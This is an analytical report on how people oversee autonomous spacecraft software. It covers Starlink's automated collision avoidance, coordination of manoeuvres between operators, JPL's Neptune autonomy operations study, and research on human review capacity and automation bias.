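Six years after Aeolus, ESA's software could propose a manoeuvre, but operators on the ground still had to implement it. ESA can automate slowly because its fleet is small, and people can deal with two serious warnings a week per satellite, although the work is tiring.

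### What a Starlink satellite decides for itself

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* explains how Starlink's system worked in 2023. It was written by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from both NASA and SpaceX.

The US military screens operators' predicted paths every eight hours, which is too slow for a satellite that keeps revising its plans. SpaceX found a way round this by requesting warnings for a very large volume around each satellite's path, so that they also cover objects expected to pass at a safe distance. The ground uploads these warnings. Each satellite then has a record of what is nearby and can check a new path without asking anyone. It works in a cycle:

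1. About every ten minutes, the satellite updates its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. If it is going to drift out of the small region the ground has assigned to it, it plans a burn to stay inside.
3. It compares the resulting path with the uploaded warnings. If any approach is too risky, it tries other paths until it finds an acceptable one.
4. It sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

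The software that keeps the satellite in its region may only change burns that are more than 12 hours away. In the last 12 hours before a burn, only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan. A satellite in its normal orbit typically carries out a burn within about five hours of finalising it.

People still choose the orbits, the regions and the acceptable risk, and they negotiate with other operators, which SpaceX did hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026. The company also decides when to retire a satellite whose hardware looks unreliable. Someone on the ground could in principle object to a manoeuvre in the hours before it happens, but the system does not wait for approval.

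In its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications in the United States, SpaceX (2026) gives the threshold as 3 in 10 million, with additional criteria based on miss distance. In 2022, the threshold was 1 in 100,000, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022).

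Starlink's current threshold is more than 300 times stricter than ESA's, but with an uncertainty of 150 metres, as in the example above, it would lead to only roughly three times as many manoeuvres. At that uncertainty, ESA's threshold requires a miss distance of about 374 metres and Starlink's about 633 metres, and a circle with the larger radius has 2.9 times the area. The difference would be larger with poorer tracking data.

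### More than a thousand manoeuvres a day

SpaceX reported that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres from 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total was 207,152 in 182 days, or one every 76 seconds. SpaceX gives yearly rates of about 36 manoeuvres per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation satellite. Those rates imply a fleet of about 9,800 satellites and an average of 42 manoeuvres per satellite per year, or about one every nine days.

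| Six months to the end of | Manoeuvres | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 277 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | 793 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 813 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 1,138 |

The first two totals come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the third from Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

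The manoeuvre totals have quadrupled in 18 months, but the danger may not have risen as much, because the fleet grew and SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring around the time of the largest jump. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding concludes that these changes make it hard to infer much about conditions in orbit.

Starlink satellites manoeuvre even when a collision is very unlikely. An approach exactly at the threshold would lead to a collision about once in 3.3 million cases. Ten satellites that repeatedly cross Starlink's orbits accounted for 13,541 of the latest manoeuvres, or 6.5%. One of them, the Chinese satellite Honghu-2, caused between nine and ten manoeuvres a day.

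### Twenty-two failures and a launch from China

The FCC also asks SpaceX to list each time a satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended. There were 22 such failures in the latest period.

| Cause given by SpaceX | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that cannot manoeuvre | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without enough screening or predictions | 5 |
| Manoeuvring satellites with a missing or inaccurate predicted path | 2 |
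| Outage of the website that delivers warnings | 3 |

SpaceX attributes every case to missing, late or poor data rather than to its satellites' decisions. That is plausible, but the list can include only the failures SpaceX noticed. If bad data made a dangerous approach look safe, the satellite would not have moved and the case might never have reached the list.

Three of the failures involved satellites from a single launch on 10 December 2025, when the Chinese company CAS Space put nine satellites into orbit on its Kinetica 1 rocket. Two days later, one of them passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometres. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering at SpaceX, said publicly that nobody had coordinated the deployment with satellites already in orbit, as Ma reports in *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*.

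CAS Space replied that the approach, if confirmed, had happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, according to Newswav's *Starlink satellites almost smash into Chinese ones, SpaceX says*. Launch safety predictions don't usually extend that far, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell explains in Jonathan's Space Report. He also says that US tracking data arrived too late for SpaceX to avoid the satellite, although the US military had catalogued this launch faster than other recent ones of its kind.

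Both companies' arguments therefore had some merit. Collision checks for a launch end soon after it, while regular screening starts only once the military has identified the new satellites, which can take from a day to several weeks. SpaceX narrows this gap for its own launches by releasing satellites at about 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic, and quickly publishing their paths. The gap is not limited to Chinese launches, since the other two failures of this kind involved satellites launched on Electron, a rocket from the American company Rocket Lab.

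Starlink-6079's software could respond in minutes, but automatic decisions could not help because the other object was not in its data. People could have supplied the missing data by exchanging predicted paths beforehand.

### When both satellites can move

When a satellite is due to pass close to a piece of debris, only one operator has to decide whether to manoeuvre, because the debris cannot. When both objects are manoeuvrable satellites, one manoeuvre can cancel out the other. If two satellites are due to pass 50 metres apart and both climb by 300 metres, they will still pass 50 metres apart, and both will have used fuel. They will also stay on course if each operator expects the other to move.

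China moved its space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. McDowell found that in one of those cases the Starlink satellite also seemed to have moved to avoid a collision. Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns* notes that it was unclear whether SpaceX would have told China about such a manoeuvre.

Frequent manoeuvres make collision avoidance harder for other operators. If a Starlink satellite makes 42 avoidance manoeuvres a year at random times, it has about an 11% chance of making one in any given 24 hours. Another operator who plans a burn a day ahead therefore cannot be sure the satellite will follow its published path. SpaceX publishes new paths every hour, which helps operators who have software to process them, but helps much less if a person has to read the update and replan the burn.

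### Who moves, by agreement

In January 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that when their satellites risk colliding, Starlink satellites will move and NASA's will hold their planned course. SpaceX sends NASA predicted paths at least three times a day. If NASA needs to make an unscreened manoeuvre within 24 hours, it must contact SpaceX, and it tries to give at least eight hours' notice even in an emergency. The NASA satellite may move instead if a fault prevents the Starlink satellite from getting out of the way.

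The agreement removes the guesswork that troubled ESA in 2019, but its commitments are fairly weak. Both sides promise only "reasonable efforts", either can withdraw with 180 days' notice, and the agreement lasts at most ten years. Hejduk and colleagues judge that it works, but point out that SpaceX has to make all the manoeuvres while NASA gives up some freedom to change course.

SpaceX has a different arrangement with some operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision well in advance, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If the first manoeuvre fails or is too small, the Starlink satellite can still move. The two teams do not have to discuss every close approach.

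Neither arrangement is enough for two automatic fleets that both plan only hours ahead. Even if one operator has agreed to make all the avoidance manoeuvres, the other's satellites may make a routine adjustment at the same time. NASA faced this problem when it planned Starling, a group of four small satellites that manoeuvre by themselves, because the rocket was originally going to release them among the Starlink satellites.

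NASA, SpaceX and their partners first considered a central service that would accept a new path only if it was free of risky approaches. They rejected this as the general rule because whoever submitted the next update would have to move, so an operator could leave the manoeuvring to others by updating less often. A service that assigned each manoeuvre by more complex rules would need details of every fleet, and operators in different countries were unlikely to accept its authority.

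They chose a shared list of risky approaches instead. Each approach starts unclaimed. An operator can claim it, promising to submit a new, safe path, or refuse it, perhaps because its satellite cannot manoeuvre. The other operator then knows whether to act. The design called for results less than a minute after an operator submits a path, and for people to monitor the trial and be able to stop it.

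NASA reports that SpaceX built the screening service and that, in the test, a Starling satellite used it to accept responsibility for resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre. The test shows that the exchange can work between two willing partners, but it does not remove the incentive to wait that Hejduk and colleagues had identified. If one operator must commit 24 hours ahead and the other only 12, the second can avoid most of the work by staying silent until the first accepts responsibility.

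### Stargaze and the rules of 2025 and 2026

SpaceX has since begun to supply the tracking data as well. Its *Stargaze* describes a system that uses nearly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites to spot passing objects and can screen for close approaches within minutes. Other operators receive Stargaze's warnings if they share their own satellites' paths (Breaking Defense, *SpaceX unveils Stargaze space tracking system*, 2026). SpaceX opened the free service to them on 25 August 2026 (donmcgee, *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026).

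SpaceX illustrates Stargaze's value with an encounter in late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour.

SpaceX suggests that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. The argument is weak in this case, because the four hours remaining were enough for a duty officer to approve a manoeuvre that software had already designed. Slow tracking was the greater danger, because screening every eight hours could have missed the change.

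The US Office of Space Commerce has also been developing a public alternative, a traffic-coordination service called TraCSS, with SpaceX among its first ten test users. The office's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* gave January 2026 as the date for the service's full release.

In its July 2026 report, SpaceX asked the FCC to make all operators publish the kind of figures that SpaceX publishes under commitments it volunteered, which the FCC wrote into the company's licences in 2021 and 2022. SpaceX also encouraged regulators to check the quality of the paths that operators share, some of which have wrongly shown satellites in stable orbits falling back to Earth. Both proposals would suit SpaceX, but they would also let outsiders compare its record with those of other fleets for the first time.

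### Is automation the only workable answer?

Human review of 1,138 manoeuvres a day would take about 190 hours, even at ten minutes each. ESA's analysts still make these decisions, but the agency expects the manual process to become impossible as traffic grows. Automation also lets a satellite use newer data, because nobody has to prepare a manoeuvre days ahead.

The number of manoeuvres is partly a result of automation, though. SpaceX can use a very strict threshold because an extra manoeuvre takes some fuel but no staff time. ESA's threshold would produce far fewer manoeuvres to review, perhaps a third as many if the simplified example is typical. That would still be hundreds a day, and SpaceX would be accepting more risk just to keep people involved. Reviewing only the most dangerous or unusual cases would make better use of staff time.

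Critics can argue that automatic fleets shift work and risk to everyone else. SpaceX's figures are only partial evidence against this. Outside its agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months, but that count excludes the hours other teams spend following Starlink's changing paths and the burns they postpone because they have promised to hold course. A university with one small satellite may find it harder to publish accurate hourly predictions than to make an occasional manoeuvre.

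The risk has also become more concentrated, because an error in shared software could affect thousands of satellites at once, whereas two ESA analysts may make different mistakes. The website outage that caused three of the 22 failures shows how a shared dependency can affect several satellites. Stargaze reduces the dependence on that website but increases other operators' dependence on SpaceX, whose satellites they often need to avoid.

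Hejduk and colleagues suggest letting licensing authorities audit the record of risky approaches and how each operator responded. An auditor could then see which operators repeatedly refused to move or waited for others to act, without approving any manoeuvre in advance. This would be a practical way to oversee automatic fleets, provided the auditor also had tracking data from a source other than the operator.

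## The Neptune tour study: supervising a spacecraft by goals and explanations

SpaceX engineers can study a Starlink satellite's decisions soon after it makes them and correct the software before the next encounter. A spacecraft at Neptune would be much harder to supervise. JPL studied how people might do it in a research project scheduled for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Its staff designed tools for an imaginary Neptune mission and tried them out.

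*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) describes a spacecraft that tours the Neptune system and repeatedly flies past Neptune's largest moon, Triton. It carries two cameras, a spectrometer and an instrument that measures plasma and particles. An onboard planner called MEXEC schedules their use. Operators send the planner goals, as Remote Agent's operators did, and afterwards work out whether it pursued them sensibly.

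### Too far away to ask

Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so a radio signal takes roughly four hours each way. If the spacecraft detects a plume erupting from Triton two hours before the plume goes out of view, the picture reaches Earth two hours after it has gone, and even an instant reply reaches the spacecraft six hours too late.

A spacecraft can tour a distant planet without an onboard planner if its team knows where its targets will be. Cassini toured Saturn using sequences that people had written. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) report in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that its team drafted them two years before the main mission and began refining each one about 20 weeks before use. But a team can't predict 20 weeks ahead whether a plume will be active, or whether a camera will reset halfway through making a map. The Neptune spacecraft's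 radio link would also be too slow to send back photographs of everything for people to sort.

In an early version of the study, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues assumed that only the ground team, not the planner, could change the trajectory (*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, 2021). A bad choice by the planner would therefore be more likely to lose an observation than to send the spacecraft off course.

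### One flyby, from goals to telemetry

Suppose the team plans to photograph two known plumes, A and B, on the next flyby. Then the latest pictures show an unexpected one, X. Scientists use a planning tool with a three-dimensional model of Triton to find when the cameras could see X. They add a goal to photograph X if the onboard detector finds it still active, and rank this goal above A and B. They can list more goals than will fit, because the planner can drop the lowest-ranked ones.

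Each goal also needs a measure of success. If the mission has to observe ten plumes, each observation counts as 10% progress. The team can then see whether adding X helps the whole mission or only makes this flyby more interesting.

An "autonomy engineer" merges everyone's goals into one file, called a task network. This new role is for someone who understands both the planner and ordinary operations. The file lists each task's priority, starting conditions, and power and memory needs. A copy of the planner on the ground simulates the most likely version of the flyby and flags goals that do not fit. The team then simulates many other versions, adjusts the goals and sends the file to the spacecraft.

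In an example with invented figures, the spacecraft has 60 minutes of camera time, just enough for X (25 minutes), A (20) and B (15). The detector finds X active, and the spacecraft photographs it first. The camera then resets, which takes 18 minutes and leaves 17, enough for B but not for A. Following its instructions, the planner skips A, the more important picture, and takes B.

To operators on the ground, this looks like a mistake. To check, they pick out the simulations in which X was active and the camera reset. If the spacecraft usually photographed B and skipped A in those runs, it probably behaved as intended. If it never did, they need to investigate.

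### Ten thousand simulated flybys

To predict outcomes, engineers and scientists describe what could vary, such as how long tasks take, how often the camera resets and how likely a plume is to be active. Each simulation uses random values from these ranges. Software then groups the results by which goals succeeded. A reviewer can open a group, look for flybys that nearly ran out of power or memory, and change the goals.

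Perseverance's team has about six hours to plan a sol and simulates only the most likely version of it. A Neptune team would probably have weeks between flybys. If a flyby lasts 20 hours and the simulator runs at eight times normal speed, 10,000 simulations take 25,000 hours, which is nearly three years on one computer but about a day on 1,000. JPL designed its prediction software to spread the work over many computers.

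In 10,000 runs, an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance should appear about ten times, but no number of runs will reveal a fault that nobody included in the model. The percentages also depend on guesses about a place that people know little about, and some scientists who tried the tools found these guesses rather arbitrary. Reviewers would do better to use a predicted 70% to compare two plans than to treat it as the true chance of success.

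### Working out what the spacecraft did

Operators of a fixed sequence compare the telemetry with a single prediction, but with a planner, several very different flybys can all be correct. Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Operations for Autonomy*, conclude that operators would have to ask whether behaviour is "in family", meaning that it resembles the range of predicted outcomes, instead of whether it is "nominal".

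This is a looser test, and a planner can loosen it further by masking faults. If the battery weakens, the planner may drop a few low-priority tasks and complete the rest. The flyby would then look like many of the simulated ones, and the team could miss the failing battery. Castano and colleagues' 2023 paper therefore recommends checking the equipment's condition closely even when the spacecraft has achieved its goals.

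The explanation tool shows each task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks, and the times that other constraints left open. In the example, it would show that when the planner reached task A, only 17 minutes were left. Rossi and colleagues found that people in different roles meant different things by "why". An autonomy engineer might want the planner's reasoning step by step, while a scientist might only need to know that a camera reset had used up the time.

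Much of the evidence never reaches Earth, because engineering data compete with science data for the same radio link. Suppose the planner revises its schedule 40 times during a flyby and saves a 2-megabyte record of the spacecraft's full state each time. Sending those records at 20 kilobits a second would take almost nine hours. Sending 100-byte messages marking the start and end of each of 60 tasks would take about five seconds in total. The study's reconstruction tool starts from short messages like these, which the flight software already produces. They show what ran and when, but the tool has to use models to infer why.

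### When the detector finds nothing

Models can also help operators work out why the onboard detector has reported no plumes. There may be none, or someone may have set the detector's threshold too high. Sending every picture to Earth would settle the question but use too much of the downlink. Castano and colleagues propose comparing the two explanations over several flybys, using the detector's known error rates and the expected number of plumes.

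Suppose there is a 5% chance that the detector's threshold is wrong. The detector finds 90% of active plumes with a correct threshold and 10% with a wrong one, and scientists expect an active plume on 60% of passes. The chance of finding nothing on one pass is then 46% with a correct threshold and 94% with a wrong one. After five independent passes without a detection, the probability that the threshold is wrong has risen from 5% to 65%, so the team should request some of the pictures.

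But if plumes are active on only 10% of passes, the same five results raise it to just 7%. The answer depends mostly on how common plumes are, which is one of the questions the mission would be designed to investigate. Returning a sample of the discarded pictures, as EO-1's operators could, would be a safer check.

### Several models of one spacecraft

The planner, the simulator and the tools that estimate the spacecraft's condition all rely on models, which can become inconsistent with one another as the equipment ages. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, explain that software cannot easily copy changes between models because one may treat a quantity as a continuous number and another as a few discrete states. Their solution is a "modeling consistency lead", an engineer who approves every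 change to a model and makes sure the owners of related models update theirs.

This is a sensible precaution, but a correction can do more harm than the mismatch it removes, as happened with Mars Global Surveyor. The lead would therefore need to have corrections tested as well as approved.

The team could avoid some mismatches by using one model for several purposes. *Operations for Autonomy* (Verma, Ingham and colleagues, 2022) describes an estimator that fills gaps in the telemetry using the same model as the onboard planner. Reusing the model makes the estimator easier to build, which matters because the project found that people are reluctant to adopt tools that require new models. But the planner and the estimator used to check it can then share an error. If the model understates how much power a heater uses, frequent battery readings will reveal the problem, but where readings are missing,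 the estimator will repeat the planner's mistake.

### Two trials with JPL staff

The first trial lasted three days and had six participants, two of whom belonged to the study team. The tools were screen mock-ups that a facilitator operated on request. The participants planned a flyby with a new plume, then received telemetry from a simulated spacecraft whose camera had reset. The spacecraft had photographed the new plume but, of the two known plumes, only the less important one.

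The participants completed the planning and the analysis, and their discussions showed how the work might change. Scientists argued about how to rank observations instead of which ones to cut. Adding the new plume reduced the chance that one scientist's observation would happen from almost 100% to 70%, which the scientist felt undermined it. The group then discussed compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy.

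Scientists also wanted the detailed predictions earlier. They first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations, and learned only later that it did so in 2% of the simulations. One scientist said that not knowing this could have caused "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing". The team might have been able to raise that small chance by changing the plan.

In the second trial, eight scientists and operators analysed two simulated flybys with competing goals and several faults. Verma and colleagues report that the tools supported the necessary work and helped the participants gain trust in the planner.

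The trials are reasonable evidence that experienced staff can understand this way of working, but much weaker evidence that they would catch mistakes. The published accounts give no count of errors found or missed and no comparison with existing tools. Greater trust is a good result only if the planner is reliable. In a more useful trial, researchers would plant errors in the goals, the models and the spacecraft's decisions, then record how many the operators found and how often they objected to a correct decision.

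| Part of the proposal | What JPL had done by 2023 | What it still had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Stating goals | Built a task network tool and used it in planning for CADRE, a group of small lunar rovers | How much time it saves, since the reported "drastic improvement" has no figures |
| Predicting outcomes | Built software to run and group simulations | Whether the predictions match a real mission |
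| Explaining decisions | Built prototypes and tested screen designs with operators | Whether operators can tell a bad decision from a surprising one |
| Estimating the spacecraft's state | Built an estimator based on the planner's model | How uncertainty grows as the amount of telemetry falls |
| New roles | Included an autonomy engineer in the trials | How many such people a mission needs |

The CADRE result comes from *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2023). Its recommendations include training people on autonomy early and not underestimating the work needed to model intent.

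### Can people review goals instead of commands?

The study's approach depends on people being able to approve goals and models instead of commands. One advantage is that reviewers could see from the simulations that the spacecraft might skip A and photograph B if the camera reset. They could then add a shorter version of A that fits into 17 minutes. A list of commands for the flyby would not have shown them what the spacecraft would do after a reset.

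But they would have to notice the problem first. If the next flyby is the last chance to see A, and nobody has included that in the priorities or the measures of success, the tools will not flag the loss as serious. The study proposes comparing every revised plan with the previous one across the whole mission to reveal side effects. This should catch effects on anything the team has chosen to measure. To catch other effects, reviewers still need to read individual simulated flybys and ask whether they would be happy with the result.

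A wrong model is harder to deal with because it can make a bad plan look good. Perseverance's three power models disagreed, so at least one was wrong. Comparing predictions with telemetry, as the Neptune study proposes, would reveal many such errors, but only after the spacecraft had acted on them. Reviewers should therefore check a change to a model at least as carefully as a command, since the model affects every later plan.

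Fixed limits would make these errors less dangerous. A rule that keeps the camera away from the Sun, or a minimum battery charge based on direct measurements, does not depend on how well the team ranked its goals. With such limits, approving goals instead of commands seems good enough when the planner is choosing what to observe, but it would be a poor way to oversee an engine burn that the spacecraft could not undo.

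If a review after a flyby shows that the planner made bad decisions, the team can correct the goals before the next flyby, but it can't recover an observation that was possible only once. Vaquero and colleagues recommend letting operators send both fixed sequences and high-level goals. A cautious team could use sequences for observations it can't repeat and let the planner handle the others, at least until it has seen how the planner behaves on a few flybys.

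JPL researchers continued to work on the analysis after a flyby. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano address onboard decisions together with faults in carrying them out, and they expect onboard planners to require a complete overhaul of ground operations. Operators need to distinguish bad decisions from faults because the remedies differ. If the planner chose badly, operators may have to change its goals or model, but if it chose well and a camera failed, changing the goals could make the next flyby worse.

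## Where human review stops scaling

As spacecraft software takes over more decisions, people approve fewer of the details. Mars Global Surveyor's operators approved exact values before sending them, while Starlink's operators approve rules that thousands of satellites apply on their own.

| Case | What people approve | When | What the software may change | Fallback | What limits oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
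| Mars Global Surveyor, Hitomi | Exact commands and values | Before uplink | Operating mode, after a fault | Contingency mode or safe hold | Errors hidden in rarely used settings |
| Voyager 2 | Exact commands | Before uplink | Antenna pointing, at scheduled resets | The next reset | Signal delay of 18.5 hours |
| Remote Agent | Goals and a test scenario | Before the experiment | The plan, the commands and the response to faults | One command to shut it down | Too many possible plans to test |
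| Earth Observing-1 | Targets and what counts as interesting | Before each schedule | Which pictures to take | Onboard fault protection | Nobody sees the discarded pictures |
| Perseverance's drives | Waypoints and limits | Every planning shift | The path between waypoints | Stop and wait | Hazards that pictures do not show |
| Perseverance's schedule | Activities and conditions | Every planning shift | Start times, order and optional activities | Fixed sequences | Too many possible days; power models that disagree |
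| OSIRIS-REx | Site, hazard map and abort threshold | Months before contact | Whether to touch the surface or leave | Back away and try again | Signal delay; one navigation system |
| DART | Targeting software and contingency plans | Before the approach, with live commands until the last minutes | Course and target | Switch targets from the ground | Speed; an asteroid nobody had seen |
| ESA's satellites | Each avoidance manoeuvre | Hours or days ahead | Nothing without approval | Cancel the burn if the risk falls | Analysts' time; slow coordination |
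| Starlink | Orbits, regions and acceptable risk | In advance | When and how to move | An objection from the ground, if it arrives in time | Number of manoeuvres; missing data |
| Neptune study | Goals, priorities and models | Weeks before a flyby | Which observations to make, and when | Fixed sequences | Signal delay; little telemetry |

For OSIRIS-REx, DART and a spacecraft at Neptune, the main limit on human review is response time, because a command from Earth can arrive too late to prevent harm. Teams with plenty of time can still have too many decisions to review, misjudge the ones they review, or lose the people who know how to review them.

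### How many decisions can people review?

A team can review every decision only if:

*spacecraft × decisions per spacecraft per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewers' available minutes per day*

Reviewers cannot spend every minute of a shift reviewing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, an eight-hour shift allows 336 minutes of review.

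| | One rover | 50 satellites | 5,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per spacecraft per day (assumed) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes per review (assumed) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total review time per day | 300 min | 1,000 min | 100,000 min |
| Reviewers needed each day | 1 | 3 | 298 |

The rover's decisions take longer to review because each day on Mars is different. For the satellites, a fleet 100 times larger needs about 100 times as many reviewers. A rich company could hire 298 people, but they would have to coordinate, since moving one satellite can affect others. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals. One said that running a large fleet without automation would take thousands of people coordinating with each other, which would be impossible.

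The result depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If reviewers checked only avoidance manoeuvres, at Starlink's recent rate of about one per satellite every nine days, nine people a day could cover 5,000 satellites, though they would have to work around the clock and answer before each manoeuvre was due.

A team sized for the average workload can also be far too small on the worst days. Suppose a faulty software update leaves 500 of the 5,000 satellites needing five minutes of attention each. A team of 298 could deal with them in ten minutes, but a team of three would need almost 14 hours. In Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, Phillip Cunio of George Mason University suggests sizing the team for the moment when the most satellites need attention at short notice. The drawback is that most of the team would have little to do on an ordinary day.

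### Fan-out and the queue

Researchers who study human–robot teams use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one operator can supervise adequately. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate it by dividing the time a robot works effectively after an instruction by the time the operator spends on it. A car needs its driver almost constantly, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of preparation has a very high fan-out.

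Cummings and Mitchell start from a similar formula:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far. If each satellite can run for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, one operator working without rest can handle 12 satellites, a number called the fan-out. The operator finishes with the twelfth satellite just as the first needs help again.

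The formula works only if the satellites need help one after another. If all 12 need it at once, the last one waits 55 minutes before the operator starts on it. If each fault becomes irreversible after 20 minutes, the operator can save only four. Satellites that share software are especially likely to fail together, so the operator of a large fleet should plan for simultaneous failures.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. With an average wait of six minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 12 to 6. To measure real delays, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. They compared four levels of automation, with three people at each level. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

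Queues caused a mean delay of 35 seconds, and working out and sending a solution took 82 seconds. Problems that the participant had not noticed caused a mean delay of 264 seconds. Allowing for delays reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%. The 36% reduction came at the highest level of automation, where the software armed and fired weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. With three people per level, the exact percentages mean little, but the long delay from unnoticed problems suggests that a shorter queue would not have been enough.

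Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, also found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate what people achieve. They distinguish between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator believes it can. An operator who expects trouble after ten minutes will check the robot then, even if it could have run for an hour. Better software may therefore not reduce the workload until operators trust it.

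*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest team an operator can manage is always at least as large as the usual fan-out estimate. Its mathematics and simulations show that the order in which an operator helps the robots makes a large difference. Better scheduling would shorten the queue at a satellite control centre, but it cannot help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

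Some military projects aim for many more vehicles per operator. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed for one operator and up to 250 drones and ground robots. The team had 183 vehicles for its final exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same US research programme, which set out to test whether one person could command more than 150 vehicles using objectives for the whole mission. An operator who gives a swarm one objective is supervising something closer to a single system than to a collection of separate vehicles. Satellite operators can supervise more satellites in the same way, but only by giving up review of what each one does.

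### Why people miss errors in good software

Psychologists call it "complacency" when people check an automated system too rarely and miss its failures, and "automation bias" when they rely too readily on its advice. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or to take a wrong action because the software recommended it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when other work competes for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

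Human review can become less effective as the software improves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If one plan in 1,000 contains a serious error, someone who reviews 230 plans a year will see one about every four years, and each correct plan in between gives them a reason to check the next less closely.

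In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether training could help. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the software missed, while others were only told that this might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to act on a wrong diagnosis.

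Subject knowledge probably also helps reviewers catch AI errors. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, measured how often 210 people agreed with wrong AI recommendations in a medical diagnosis task. Non-specialists had the most to gain from the AI but were also the most likely to accept its wrong recommendations. A mission that relied on AI to make up for less experienced reviewers would run the same risk.

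### Do these results apply to mission teams?

Most of these experiments tested individuals working in real time. A rover team has hours to check a plan, a simulator to run it on, and members who look for different problems. A reviewer who misses a problem at first may still find it later. The results therefore apply more directly to people watching a large fleet than to people reviewing a rover's plan.

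But a planning shift has the conditions that produce complacency, since reviewers have other work to do and the software is usually right. The review also finds that automation bias affects teams, so adding reviewers does not guarantee more scrutiny. A simulator can strengthen a wrong belief if it repeats the planner's mistake. One inexpensive precaution would be to have one person do nothing but review for part of each shift. Another would be to rehearse with both wrong recommendations and missing alarms planted, because Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that practice with one does not prepare people for the other.

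The evidence on loss of skill is thinner. Cummings and Mitchell list it among the drawbacks of partial automation, but their half-hour sessions were too short to measure it. A rough comparison comes from Perseverance's team, where some qualified operators who had moved to other projects needed about five weeks, including refresher shifts, to requalify. They may have spent part of that time waiting for suitable shifts, and they had been away from the rover rather than supervising software. Still, their experience suggests that a team shouldn't expect people to immediately take over work they haven't done for a long time.

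Human intervention can also do harm. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees didn't want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another said their company let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the risk. An abort command needs as much testing as the function it stops, and operators need to know when not to use it.

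### The layoffs of February 2024

On 7 February 2024 JPL laid off 570 employees and contractors, including nine members of Perseverance's robotics team. Verma and colleagues report that the nine left immediately, with no time to hand over their work. A tenth person left a week later, as already planned. The team shrank by 17.2% in a week, losing as many people as it normally lost in 15 months.

The mission cancelled planning on the day of the layoffs. By the next day, the team's leaders had confirmed that they could staff every shift for the rest of the month. An outsider might have thought the team had absorbed the loss.

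Longer-term work suffered more. The group that analyses the robotic arm's telemetry had lost four people, or 36% of its staff, and at first had time only for daily operations. It suspended an investigation into a noise in the test rover's arm, so nobody could use that arm. The sampling group also lost four people, including its deputy leader, who was the mission's technical authority on the drill. It suspended an investigation into the test rover's drill, which had been out of use since late 2022.

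Postponing investigations and work on the test rover seriously weakens oversight, even if every daily plan still gets reviewed, because this work reveals which assumptions are wrong. A team can put it off for months without missing a shift, so a manager who looks only at the staffing schedule may not see the damage.

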